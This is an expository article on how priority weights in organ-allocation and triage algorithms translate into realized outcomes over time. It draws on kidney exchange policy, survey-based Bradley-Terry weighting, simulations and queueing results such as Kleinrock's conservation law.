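# How Sequential Decisions Distort the Values an AI Allocator Appears to Hold

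## How an allocator uses priority weights over time

An allocation algorithm, or allocator, decides who receives something scarce, such as a donated kidney or a loan. It decides one case at a time, using priority weights, which are numbers that set how much a person or an attribute counts. When a committee doubles the weight on children, most people who read the rule will take it as a statement of what the system values. The realized outcome is what happens to children over the following years: how many get a transplant, how long they wait, and how many die before getting one. This outcome can be very different from what readers would expect from the weight, even when the software does exactly what its designers asked. Much of the evidence comes from organ transplantation, because its rules are public and registries record what happens to the people waiting.

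### The loop

The pool is everyone waiting at a given moment. Some people leave it without receiving a resource because they get better, become too ill or die. When a resource arrives or a scheduled matching date comes, the allocator carries out a match run, which is one execution of the algorithm on the current pool. It picks the option with the highest weighted value. The people it picks leave, everyone else stays, and newcomers join before the next run. So a rule that favors the young leaves an older pool, and the next run applies the same weights to it.

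The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) counts a record 49,249 adults who joined the American kidney waiting list during 2024, and 27,660 kidney transplants. That year, 3,743 candidates came off the list because they had died and 4,901 because they had become too sick for surgery. Of the adults who joined between 2019 and 2021, 45.3% had received a transplant after three years, 28.2% were still waiting, 6.7% had died, and 19.8% had left the list for other reasons.

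Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, writes the bookkeeping of such a loop as a queueing model. Patients of class i arrive at rate λ_i. Each one who is waiting drops out at rate d_i, and L_i is the average number waiting. In the long run arrivals have to equal departures:

λ_i = (transplants per unit of time) + d_i × L_i

The share of the class that gets an organ is therefore 1 − d_i × L_i / λ_i. Suppose 100 patients arrive each year (λ_i), a waiting patient drops out at a rate of 0.1 a year (d_i), and 400 are waiting on average (L_i). Then 40 a year drop out and 60% get an organ. If the average queue shrinks to 300, the share rises to 70%. The priority weight is not in this formula, so it can affect the share only through L_i, which also depends on how fast organs arrive, who else is waiting and which organs suit which patients.

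### Kidney exchange and deceased-donor lists

Kidney exchange exists because many people who want to give a kidney to a relative or friend cannot. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with their intended recipient. Two incompatible donor-patient pairs can help each other if each donor's kidney suits the other's patient. Three or more pairs can do the same in a ring, and an exchange of either size is called a cycle. A chain starts with someone who offers a kidney to a stranger and asks for nothing back. The recipient's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. The last donor either gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or waits as a "bridge donor" to start another chain in a later match run. Many programs cap the length of cycles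 because they want all the operations in a cycle to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

Exchanges let pairs accumulate and match them at intervals. The British scheme runs matching in January, April, July and October, under the national blood and transplant service's policy, *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (NHSBT, 2026). A selected match may not lead to a transplant, because laboratory tests can reveal a problem or someone can fall ill. Barkel and colleagues report that around 69% of the transplants selected in Britain from 2019 to 2023 went ahead. The next run can therefore include people who were selected in an earlier one.

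An exchange can wait until enough living donors have gathered for a good combination, but organs from people who have died arrive unpredictably and do not keep. UNOS, the organization behind the American matching computer, explains in its guide *How we match organs* that the system first screens out every candidate excluded by blood type, body size or another medical factor. It then ranks the rest for that particular organ, and offers go out in that order. For hearts, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, treat each allocation as a decision that must be made immediately and cannot be undone.

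A kidney exchange chooses many transplants at once, so a weight on one patient can change who else gets a kidney. On a deceased-donor list, a weight moves a patient up or down the queue for a single organ.

Blood type limits the choice in both settings. The rules below come from the National Kidney Foundation's *What Blood Types Match?*

| Blood type | As a patient, can receive from | As a donor, can give to |
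|---|---|---|
| O | O | O, A, B, AB |
| A | A, O | A, AB |
| B | B, O | B, AB |
| AB | O, A, B, AB | AB |

Type O patients can accept only type O kidneys, which patients of every other blood type can also accept, so they may compete with every other group for every organ they can use. They are also the largest group, at 53.0% of the adults on the American kidney list. In an exchange, a type O patient whose donor is type AB is in the worst position, because the patient needs a kidney that everyone can use and offers one that only AB patients, the rarest group, can accept. Some patients also have antibodies against most donors' tissue. The standard American measure of this is the calculated panel reactive antibody score (CPRA), the percentage of potential donors whose organs a patient's antibodies rule out. People are hard-to-match if their blood type or antibodies make them compatible with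 few of the resources that arrive.

All this counts as AI because it involves optimization and prediction. Once an exchange allows cycles of three pairs, finding the largest set of transplants is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands have used algorithms from the AI community for this task, and that the moral decision is then hard to separate from a computation that apparently exceeds human abilities. The American lung score relies on prediction because it ranks patients partly by their expected survival. Zilberstein and colleagues go further by using machine learning to build the policy that chooses among heart patients.

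### Three places where a weight can sit

A weight of 2 means little until one knows what the algorithm does with it.

In the exchange run by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, priority weights are points added to each match. The allocator looks for the set of cycles and chains with the highest total points, using no pair twice. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) lists the points that took effect that October. Every match starts with 100 points. A type O patient adds 100 and a type A patient adds 25. A patient whose own donor is type A adds 250, and one whose donor is type AB adds 500. Points for antibodies range from zero for a CPRA below 20 to 2,000 for a CPRA of 100. Waiting adds 0.07 points a day, so a patient would have to wait about 78 years to gain as many points as a CPRA of 100 adds.

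When an allocator maximizes the sum of the weights, a large enough weight can lead it to choose one patient's transplant over other patients' transplants. Freedman and colleagues describe a pool of four pairs (patient's blood type first, donor's second): AB-O, O-A, A-AB and O-AB. The allocator can match the first three in a cycle, or it can match AB-O with O-AB and leave out the other two. On the OPTN's points for blood type alone, the three-way cycle scores 1,175 and the two-way cycle 800, so three people get kidneys. If the patient in the O-AB pair has a CPRA of 95, worth 500 points, the two-way cycle scores 1,300 and is chosen, so only two people get kidneys. With a CPRA of 94, the two-way cycle would score only 1,100 and lose.

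The composite allocation score for lungs gives each candidate points for several weighted attributes, and the candidate with the highest total for a given organ ranks first. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network (OPTN), explains that the OPTN's board raised the weight on placement efficiency, which depends on the distance between the donor's and candidate's hospitals, from 10% to 15%. The board cut the other weights in proportion, so the weight on expected waiting-list survival fell from 25% to about 23.6%. The change is larger than it looks, because a full placement score could make up for a deficit of 40% of the waiting-list survival scale under the old weights and can make up for about 64% under the new ones. Members of the public who commented on the change read it as a statement of values, and objected that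 the board had taken points from patients' medical condition and given them to efficiency. They cannot tell from the percentages how many people will do better or worse as a result.

A ranking uses only the order of the scores, and Okada proves a similar result for a whole system over time. In the model, all patients have the same chance of being compatible with an organ, and patients in higher-priority classes drop out at least as fast as those in lower ones. The best policy for any set of welfare weights is then to rank the classes in a fixed order and give each organ to the highest class that has a compatible patient. Doubling a weight doesn't affect the allocation unless it changes that order. Okada's weights apply to the average benefit per arriving patient, so a class's rank depends on its weight times the benefit of a transplant, divided by its arrival rate. If two classes benefit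 equally, but one has weight 2 and 100 arrivals a year and the other has weight 1 and 40 arrivals, the second ranks higher, at 0.025 against 0.020, because one organ raises the average of a smaller group by more. Okada offers the model as a benchmark, and real compatibility differs a great deal between patients.

The British exchange uses its points only to break ties. NHSBT lists five criteria, which the algorithm applies in strict order. It first maximizes the number of two-way exchanges (including three-way ones that contain a two-way exchange to fall back on), then the total number of transplants, and then applies two criteria about the structure of the exchanges. The match score comes last and decides only between solutions that are equal on the other four. Within that score, each earlier run in which a patient took part adds 50 points, and the highest possible antibody score is also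 50. Taking part in one quarterly run therefore counts as much as the most extreme sensitization, whereas the equivalent in the American table is 78 years of waiting. This difference does not establish that Britain cares less about sensitized patients, because the two sets of points serve different purposes.

Freedman and colleagues also use their weights, which they derived from a survey, only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants with everyone counting equally. It then solves the problem again with the weights, without allowing fewer transplants. In the four-pair pool above, it chooses the three-way cycle whatever weight the patient in the O-AB pair has. The weights do matter in a simpler pool, with one type A patient who has a type B donor and two type B patients who each have a type A donor. Only one of the type B patients can get a transplant, and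 the weights determine which.

### Stated weight and realized outcome

The gap is the difference between how much a group seems to count, judging by its priority weight, and what that group experiences over time.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two people waiting for a kidney. Ana has blood type A and a priority weight of 2, and Ben has blood type O and a weight of 1. If a type A kidney arrives, Ana gets it whatever her weight, because Ben can't use it. Her weight would matter if the kidney were type O, since both of them could use it. Ana would then get it because her weight is higher.

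Ana's weight matters only when another patient could use the same organ. In Okada's model, each waiting patient is compatible with an arriving organ with the same probability ρ, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n other patients could use it is 1 − (1 − ρ)^n. If ρ is 0.1, this chance is 41% with five others on the list and more than 99% with fifty. Scarcity, meaning how far demand exceeds supply, lengthens the list, so weights matter more often.

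The gap can also mislead in the other direction, when an observer infers an allocator's values from its results. UNOS does not list blood type among the factors that rank kidney candidates, although blood type does determine who passes the compatibility screen. Lentine and colleagues report that in 2024, type AB adults on the American kidney list received deceased-donor transplants at a rate of 43.7 per 100 patient-years, and type O adults at 19.4. An AB patient can accept kidneys of all four blood types and an O patient only one, which would produce a difference in this direction without anyone intending it, though the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect their rates. Someone who saw only the two rates might infer that the system counts an AB patient more than twice as much as an O patient, a figure called an implied weight.

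The gap has three main sources. The first is timing, because the interval between match runs affects who is in the pool together and who leaves before the allocator gets to them. The second is the composition of the pool, because a weight can change a decision only if the people waiting give the allocator a choice. The third is myopic optimization, in which the allocator takes the best option for today without considering what that leaves for later matches. Some designers try to correct this with "potentials", which are estimates of a person's or an organ's value to future matches.

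## Turning value judgments into weights and testing the result

Committees set the weights in most kidney exchanges, often without explaining how they arrived at the numbers. Freedman and colleagues instead ran two surveys of the public, turned the answers into scores and put the scores into a matching algorithm. They then simulated five years of kidney exchange to see who got a transplant. They present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights on real patients, since a real exchange would have to involve doctors, patients and donors in choosing the weights.

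### From survey answers to scores

The first survey went to 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each named four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as something that ought to count, health behavior such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Dependents came fourth with 18, and the researchers kept only the top three. This was a major decision because excluded attributes have a weight of zero. The instructions also mentioned age as an example, which gave it an advantage.

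The weight people give to age depends on which other attributes they can consider. In the German survey reported in *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, respondents considered several attributes together, and age had a relative weight of about 12 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 25 for health status and 50 for quality of life. In the American survey, which offered only three attributes, age had the largest effect.

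For the second survey, the researchers gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day (before diagnosis), and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. That makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. For each of the 28 pairs, a new group of 289 people chose which patient should get the only available kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

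The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each profile i a positive score p_i and assumes that

P(i is chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Software then finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. In the paper's small example, 63 of 100 people choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. With a's score fixed at 1, the best fit is 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59. The match isn't exact because two free scores have to account for three percentages. The predictions depend only on the ratios between scores, so multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change them.

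| Profile | Comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score | Compressed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks often, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks often, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks often, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
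| 70, drinks often, cancer | 6% | 0.00277 | 0.993 |

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed factor, but their table for it seems to swap the scores of three pairs of profiles. A young heavy drinker with cancer should score the product of the scores for drinking alone and cancer alone, 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038. The table instead gives that profile 0.089 and gives 0.038 to the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. Swapping the scores in the second and third rows, the fourth and fifth, and the sixth and seventh corrects the arithmetic and puts the profiles in the same order as in the table above.

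### Maximum matching first, then the scores

The scores only break ties because the survey never asked whether two patients with one profile should come before three with another. To write the two steps as formulas, let x_c be 1 if the allocator uses cycle or chain c and 0 if it doesn't, let |c| be the number of patients who get a kidney through c, and let W_c be the sum of those patients' scores. The allocator solves two integer programs, which are optimization problems whose variables must be whole numbers:

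1. Maximize Σ |c| x_c, using no pair twice. Call the result Q.
2. Maximize Σ W_c x_c, using no pair twice and keeping Σ |c| x_c ≥ Q.

An exchange limited to two-way swaps wouldn't need the last condition. Gentry, Mankowski and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation*, prove that if every patient has a positive weight, the set of swaps with the highest total weight also contains as many transplants as possible. This is because any group of patients who can all get kidneys through swaps is part of some largest possible group, so adding patients to a smaller group to reach that size always raises the total weight.

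The guarantee fails when weights are assigned to matches instead of patients, which is necessary if the designer wants to account for the distance between two hospitals. Gentry and colleagues report that one set of match weights that UNOS tested gave about 3% fewer transplants than were possible, and they prove that the loss can reach half. For a pool of n pairs, they propose keeping every match weight between n − 1 and n + 1. With 50 pairs, 25 swaps are then worth at least 1,225 and 24 swaps at most 1,224, so the weights can only affect the choice between plans with the same number of swaps.

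### Five simulated years

The simulator builds on tools from FutureMatch, an earlier system that combines human value judgments with machine learning. Each day, some pairs join the pool, others leave, and the allocator matches pairs in the pool. Each match from the day before goes ahead with a probability of 0.5. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 five-year simulations with the survey scores and 20 with an algorithm that breaks ties arbitrarily.

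About 61.7% of pairs found a match under both algorithms. Both find the largest number of transplants in every run, but they leave different people in the pool, so their overall match rates could have differed. Each profile had roughly the same 62% chance without the scores, but with them the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

The top profile's score, however, is about 361 times the bottom one's. Some of the difference is arithmetic, because a group that starts with a 62% chance can't improve it by more than a factor of 1.6. A patient who loses a tie also stays in the pool and may win the next one. But the main reason is that many patients never depend on a tie. The researchers separated out the "underdemanded" pairs, in which the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB, or both. Among these hard-to-match pairs, a high score substantially raised the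 chance of a match and a low score substantially reduced it. The other pairs found matches at about the same high rate under both algorithms.

So the public's preference for younger patients barely affected a 70-year-old with an easily matched blood type, but put one with type O blood at a large disadvantage. The survey did not mention blood type, so respondents had no chance to say whether they wanted this difference.

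The researchers then replaced the scores with the compressed weights in the table, which keep the same order but differ by only 0.7% from highest to lowest. The results barely changed. Other sets of weights with the same order also made little difference.

### Why order survives and size does not

A mathematical result explains this for two-way swaps. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) shows that when weights belong to patients, a simple procedure finds the best of the largest matchings. It goes through the patients from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one who can get a kidney alongside everyone already kept. The procedure uses only the order of the weights, so a ratio of 361 and a ratio of 1.007 give the same answer.

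The size of the weights doesn't matter in two-way exchange, as this example illustrates. Call the patients in the first, second, third and eighth rows of the table A, B, C and H, and suppose the allocator can match either A and H or B and C. The original scores favor A and H, by 1.003 to 0.339, while the compressed weights favor B and C, by 1.997 to 1.993. But in two-way exchange, if one matchable group is larger than another, at least one member of the larger group can always join the smaller one. A alone is a smaller group than B and C, so A can get a kidney together with either B or C. Either combination beats both of the original options under both sets of weights, so the conflict disappears.

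With three-way cycles, the two sets of weights can lead to different choices. Suppose a fifth patient, X, can join a cycle with A and H or a cycle with B and C, and no other exchange is possible. Both cycles give three transplants, but an algorithm using the original scores would select the first, and one using the compressed weights would select the second. Freedman and colleagues' program allows longer cycles, so no theorem guarantees that the two sets of weights will agree in it. Their near agreement is an experimental result about these simulated pools. Daily matching probably helped, because when only a few pairs arrive between runs, most ties should be between two individual patients. An exchange that lets pairs build up for three months may have more conflicts between groups, and its designers would have to repeat the compression test on their own data.

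None of this applies to an allocator whose weights can override the number of transplants, as the OPTN's points did in the earlier four-pair example.

### What a Bradley-Terry score measures

Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that, under the model, people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time. Likewise, a ratio of 361 means that about one choice in 362 would go to the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer. Freedman and colleagues reject the reading that the first pair of scores makes one life count about four times as much as the other.

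How often people choose one patient over another can be unrelated to how strongly they prefer that patient. If everyone thinks a 30-year-old should come very slightly ahead of a 31-year-old, everyone will choose the 30-year-old, and the ratio of choices has no upper limit. If 60 out of 100 people think patient A matters ten times as much as patient B, and the other 40 lean slightly toward B, the ratio is only 60 to 40, or 1.5.

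Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, present a theorem showing that if each option has its own score, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by how often a random respondent prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. In the table, ranking the profiles by comparisons won does give the same order as ranking them by score. Halpern and colleagues point out that the rule favors broadly acceptable options over those with strong but narrower support. It is also sensitive to near-duplicates. If the researchers had added several more profiles of elderly drinkers, the order of the other eight could have changed, and the outcome of this procedure depends almost entirely on the order.

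The size of the scores also depends on how steady people's answers are. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put six kidney dilemmas repeatedly to 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same dilemma between 6% and 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the dilemma involved more trade-offs. Suppose everyone prefers patient A but one answer in ten is a slip. The Bradley-Terry ratio is then 9. If respondents concentrate harder and slip only once in fifty, it becomes 49, although nobody's values have changed. (Not every change is a slip. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer attributes over time.)

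Language models answer even more consistently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared human answers to 14 kidney dilemmas with those of several models. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of answers, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 0.24%. For a single pair of profiles, those percentages would give ratios of about 5 and 416. A designer who used a model in place of survey respondents could get enormous scores that reflect only how rarely the model varies its answers.

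To learn how many times more one group counts than another, researchers have to ask about numbers. In a person trade-off, described in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, people say how many patients of one kind they consider equivalent to a given number of another kind. The answers depend heavily on the case. *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value* describes an Australian trade-off survey in which children under two counted for more than adults of 40 or 55 when the treatment prevented pain, but for less when it prevented mental health problems. The pairwise survey is enough to set a weight that only breaks ties, but a weight used to choose between one transplant and two should be based on person trade-off questions about kidneys.

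### Letting the weights vary as opinions do

With a single set of scores, a patient whom 81% of people would choose wins every one-against-one tie, and the other 19% have no influence. *Aligning With Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses the same survey answers but estimates how opinions vary across the population. It models a person's weights on youth, light drinking and good health as a random draw, β, from a normal distribution N(μ, Σ), where μ holds the average weights and Σ describes how they vary. Whenever a pair joins the pool, the simulator draws a new β and uses it to value each patient that pair's donor could give to. The draw represents the public's range of views, not the donor's own. As before, these values only break ties between the largest matchings.

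Over 50 simulated five-year runs, about 62% of patients found a match whether the allocator used no weights, fixed scores or sampled weights. With fixed scores, it matched patients with the top profile almost every time. Sampled weights also favored the popular profiles, but less strongly, so patients whom most people would pass over had a better chance of a match than under fixed scores.

Freedman argues that the share of patients matched in each profile is a poor test, since it assumes that everyone is better satisfied when high-scoring patients get more kidneys. The follow-up instead ranks each recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8, in the order drawn for the donor's pair. The median rank was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with neither. The objection to the old measure is fair, but the new one is almost bound to favor the new algorithm, because the algorithm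 maximizes values from the same draws that determine the ranks. The new measure also omits patients who never got a kidney.

The follow-up changes two conclusions. Fixed scores are only one way to translate a divided public's views into an allocation, and the alternative does not reduce the number of transplants in the simulation. The size of the weights can also matter again, because a patient's value now depends on the donor, so going down a sorted list of patients no longer works. The drawback is that two patients with identical profiles can be treated differently because of a random draw.

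### A rule of treatment or a promise about outcomes

Every survey question was about two patients and one kidney, but the researchers judged the result by what happened to groups over five years. A designer has to decide whether the weight is about a single choice between two patients or about group outcomes over time.

On the treatment view, a weight is a rule for choosing who goes first when two people could use the same kidney. The exchange can keep such a rule because it controls its own decisions, even though it doesn't control who joins the pool or what blood type they have. Auditors can check the rule case by case, and a doctor can explain it to a patient. Some priorities also make the most sense this way. Gentry and colleagues describe priority for people who once donated a kidney as fair recompense for the gift, whether or not it encourages anyone else to donate. If former donors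 still waited a long time because many of them had type O blood, the exchange would have kept its promise to give them priority. A promise about outcomes could mean moving one former donor down the list because other former donors had done well.

On the outcome view, a weight is meant to change what happens to people, and it fails if it doesn't. Patients join an exchange to get a kidney, so winning ties is worth nothing to them unless it helps them get one. The American points for antibodies are meant to offset a biological disadvantage, and only transplant rates can show whether 2,000 points are too many or too few. Looking at outcomes can also reveal a wrong that isn't visible in any single decision. Gentry and colleagues write that it would be unacceptable to deny transplants to an ethnic minority even if its members survived less long afterward. An allocator that ranked everyone by expected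 survival could do that while applying the same rule to every patient.

The treatment view fits better where priority is owed to the patient, as with former donors, and the outcome view fits better where priority compensates for a disadvantage. The committee should record which view it had in mind, because only weights meant to achieve an outcome need new numbers when the pool changes. A procedure that fits weights to target outcomes is one way to get them.

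### Choosing an outcome measure

A designer who takes the outcome view still has to pick a measure, and common measures can rank the same policies differently. In a hypothetical pool, ten patients join on the same day. Four are frail and will die at the end of the year if still waiting, and the other six can wait longer. The fast policy matches four of the sturdier patients after a month. The patient policy lets the pool grow for six months and so matches five of the sturdier patients. The frail-first policy takes three months to find suitable kidneys for the four frail patients.

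| Policy | Chance of a match | Average wait of those matched | Deaths in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 1 month | 4 |
| Patient | 50% | 6 months | 4 |
| Frail-first | 40% | 3 months | 0 |

Each policy is best on one measure. Registries often report deaths per 100 patient-years of waiting, and this rate is 63 under the fast policy and 53 under the patient policy, although the same four people die under both. The patient policy looks safer only because it keeps healthier people waiting longer, which adds patient-years without adding deaths.

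Chang and colleagues found a disagreement of this sort in data from the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, an American exchange. They simulated 25 monthly arrivals of 200 pairs each, used OPTN-style weights, and allowed only two-way swaps. When several solutions were equally good, one version took whichever the optimization software returned, and another shuffled the problem's variables and constraints before solving. Both versions matched 1,243.5 patients on average, but shuffling cut the average wait from 3.71 months to 3.53 and the 90th-percentile wait from 11.1 months to 10.4. These waiting times cover only the patients who found a match, about a quarter of those who joined, so a policy that never matched the hardest-to-match patients could improve both figures.

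## Calculating what a weight is worth at a given level of scarcity

In simple cases, the effect of a weight can be calculated with a few lines of algebra, without simulation. The effect depends on how crowded the system is. An emergency department can usually treat everyone who comes, so priority changes only how long people wait. A waiting list for deceased-donor organs has more patients than organs, so priority also changes who receives an organ.

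### Strict priority in a queue that can serve everyone

Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013), in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, analyze an idealized emergency department with two classes of patient and, in effect, one doctor. On average, one patient of each class arrives every 25 minutes and each treatment takes ten minutes. The doctor therefore has 20 minutes of work in every 25, so the load, or share of capacity in use, is 0.8. Queueing theorists write the load as ρ, the letter Okada uses for the chance of compatibility.

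Suppose one class has strict priority, so the doctor never takes a low-priority patient while a high-priority patient is waiting. The priority is non-preemptive, meaning the doctor finishes one treatment before starting the next. Let ρ_H and ρ_L be the loads from the high- and low-priority classes, and let W_H and W_L be their average waits before treatment. Let W_0 be the average time left on the current treatment when someone arrives.

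A favored patient waits for the current treatment to end and for the favored patients already in line, whose treatments will take ρ_H × W_H on average:

W_H = W_0 + ρ_H W_H

A patient in the other class waits for the same work, which adds up to W_H. This patient also waits for the low-priority patients ahead in line, and for every favored patient who arrives in the meantime and goes in first:

W_L = W_H + ρ_L W_L + ρ_H W_L

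The two loads add up to ρ, so W_L = W_H / (1 − ρ). The low class waits twice as long as the high class at a load of 0.5, five times as long at 0.8 and 20 times as long at 0.95, although the rule is the same each time. The ratio agrees with Cobham's 1954 strict-priority formula, which *Time Dependent Priority Queues* (Kleinrock and Finkelstein, 1967) derives again as a special case of its own formula.

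At a load of 0.8, strict priority makes the low class wait five times as long as the favored class, regardless of how many patients are favored, but the waits themselves depend on that share. Without priority, everyone in this department would wait 40 minutes on average. If a tenth of the patients are favored, their wait falls to 9 minutes and everyone else's rises to 43. If nine-tenths are favored, their wait falls only to 29 minutes and the remaining tenth wait 143.

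### The conservation law

Those numbers follow a pattern that Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved in general. Multiply each class's average wait by its load and add up the results. The total is the same under every rule in a large family:

ρ_H W_H + ρ_L W_L = ρ W_0 / (1 − ρ)

Priority can therefore move waiting from one class to another but can't reduce the total. When the two classes are the same size, each minute saved per favored patient, on average, adds a minute to the average wait of the others. When the favored class is a tenth of the load, saving its members an average of nine minutes adds only one minute to everyone else's average wait.

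Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, gives a short proof for a single server. If two patients whom a doctor sees one after the other swap places, the first waits longer by the length of the second's treatment, and the second waits less by the length of the first's. Multiplying each change by that patient's own treatment time gives the product of the two treatment times, positive for the first patient and negative for the second. The sum of all waits, each multiplied by the patient's treatment time, therefore doesn't change. Since a series of such swaps can turn any order into any other, the sum is the same for every order.

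Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran (2018), in *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues*, list three conditions for Kleinrock's version. The server doesn't interrupt a treatment, is never idle while someone is waiting, and doesn't use information about how long a treatment will take. The third condition matters in practice. Suppose a 10-minute case and a 30-minute case arrive together. If the short case goes first, the long one waits 10 minutes, and Dijkstra's sum is 10 × 30 = 300. If the long case goes first, the short one waits 30 minutes, and the sum is 30 × 10, which is also 300. But the average wait is 5 minutes in the first order and 15 in the second. A department that sees short cases first can therefore reduce average waiting, and Kleinrock's law doesn't apply to it.

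The law can also fail with more than one server. In Dijkstra's counterexample, three customers with service times of 1, 1 and 2 arrive together at two servers. One of them has to wait for one unit of time, and the sum is 1 if that customer has a short service and 2 if they have the long one. The problem disappears on average if service times have the same distribution in every class. Sharif, Stanford and colleagues (2014) make this kind of assumption to calculate waiting times for several servers in *A multi-class multi-server accumulating priority queue with application to health care*.

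Dijkstra also states that the order of service must not affect who arrives or how long anyone's service takes. This condition fails when patients leave while they wait, or when they get sicker and then need longer treatment.

### Priority that grows with waiting

Kleinrock (1964), in *A delay dependent queue discipline*, proposed a rule that lets a designer control the gap in waiting times between classes, which strict priority does not. Each patient starts with a priority of zero and gains priority in proportion to the time spent waiting, with favored patients gaining it faster. When the doctor is free, the patient with the highest priority goes in. A less favored patient who has waited long enough can therefore go ahead of a favored patient who has just arrived.

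Let r be the low class's growth rate divided by the high class's. The formulas for two classes in Kleinrock and Finkelstein reduce to

W_H / W_L = 1 − ρ(1 − r)

If r is 0, this is strict priority, and if r is 1, it is first come, first served. The table uses the emergency department with two classes of equal size, ten-minute treatments and different arrival rates. In the last two columns, favored patients gain priority four times as fast as the others, so r = 1/4.

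| Load | Wait with no priority | Strict priority: high, low | Low ÷ high | Growth rates 4:1: high, low | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 min | 7, 13 min | 2 | 8, 12 min | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 40 min | 13, 67 min | 5 | 23, 57 min | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 190 min | 18, 362 min | 20 | 85, 295 min | 3.5 |

Someone who read "4 to 1" in the rules might expect the low class to wait four times as long. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020) prove in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* that it does in the limit as the load approaches 1, for any number of classes. At lower loads the ratio is smaller, because the doctor is often free or has only one patient to choose from.

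Stanford and colleagues point out that a designer can choose growth rates to produce any ratio of average waits up to the one that strict priority gives. At a load of 0.5, strict priority makes the low class wait twice as long, so no choice of rates can make it wait three times as long. They also test their department against Canadian triage targets. At least 85% of "less urgent" patients, who are the favored class here, should start treatment within an hour, and at least 80% of "not urgent" patients within two. At a load of 0.8, practically any growth rates meet the not-urgent target. The less-urgent target requires the not-urgent class to gain priority at no more than slightly less than half the other class's rate, so a range of weights meets both targets.

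The ratio can improve for the favored class while its members wait longer. When the load rises from 0.8 to 0.95 with growth rates of 4 to 1, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the favored class's own wait rises from 23 minutes to 85. Under strict priority, that wait would rise from 13 minutes to 18. Oz and colleagues show that under growing priority every class's wait grows without limit as the load approaches 1, whereas under strict priority only the lowest class's does. In one of their simulations, a surge of low-priority patients raises the load from 0.7 to 0.999, and the queues for all three classes become long. After a switch to strict priority, only the lowest class's queue stays long.

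The same happens when arrivals exceed capacity for a while. At a load of 1.1, the emergency department in the table would fall behind by 0.6 patients an hour. With growth rates of 4 to 1, favored patients would make up a fifth of the backlog. After 24 hours, they would be waiting about 52 minutes and the others about three and a half hours. Under strict priority, favored patients would wait about 22 minutes on average however long the overload lasted. Oz and colleagues propose combining the two rules so that the lowest class always goes last and priority among the others grows with waiting, which protects the favored classes but makes the lowest class wait longer.

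### The same weight under other rules

A weight of 4 can have quite different effects under similar-sounding rules. Kleinrock and Finkelstein also let priority grow with a power of waiting time. If it grows with the square, coefficients of 4 and 1 put patients in the same order as coefficients of 2 and 1 under the original rule.

Gupta and colleagues describe a lottery called relative priority. Whenever the server is free, each waiting person's chance of going next is proportional to the weight of their class. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, with weights of 4 and 1, the low-weight class waits 1.5 times as long as the high-weight class at a load of 0.5, 2.3 times as long at 0.8 and 3.4 times as long at 0.95. At a load of 0.8, growth rates of 3.5 to 1 would produce the same average waits as this lottery.

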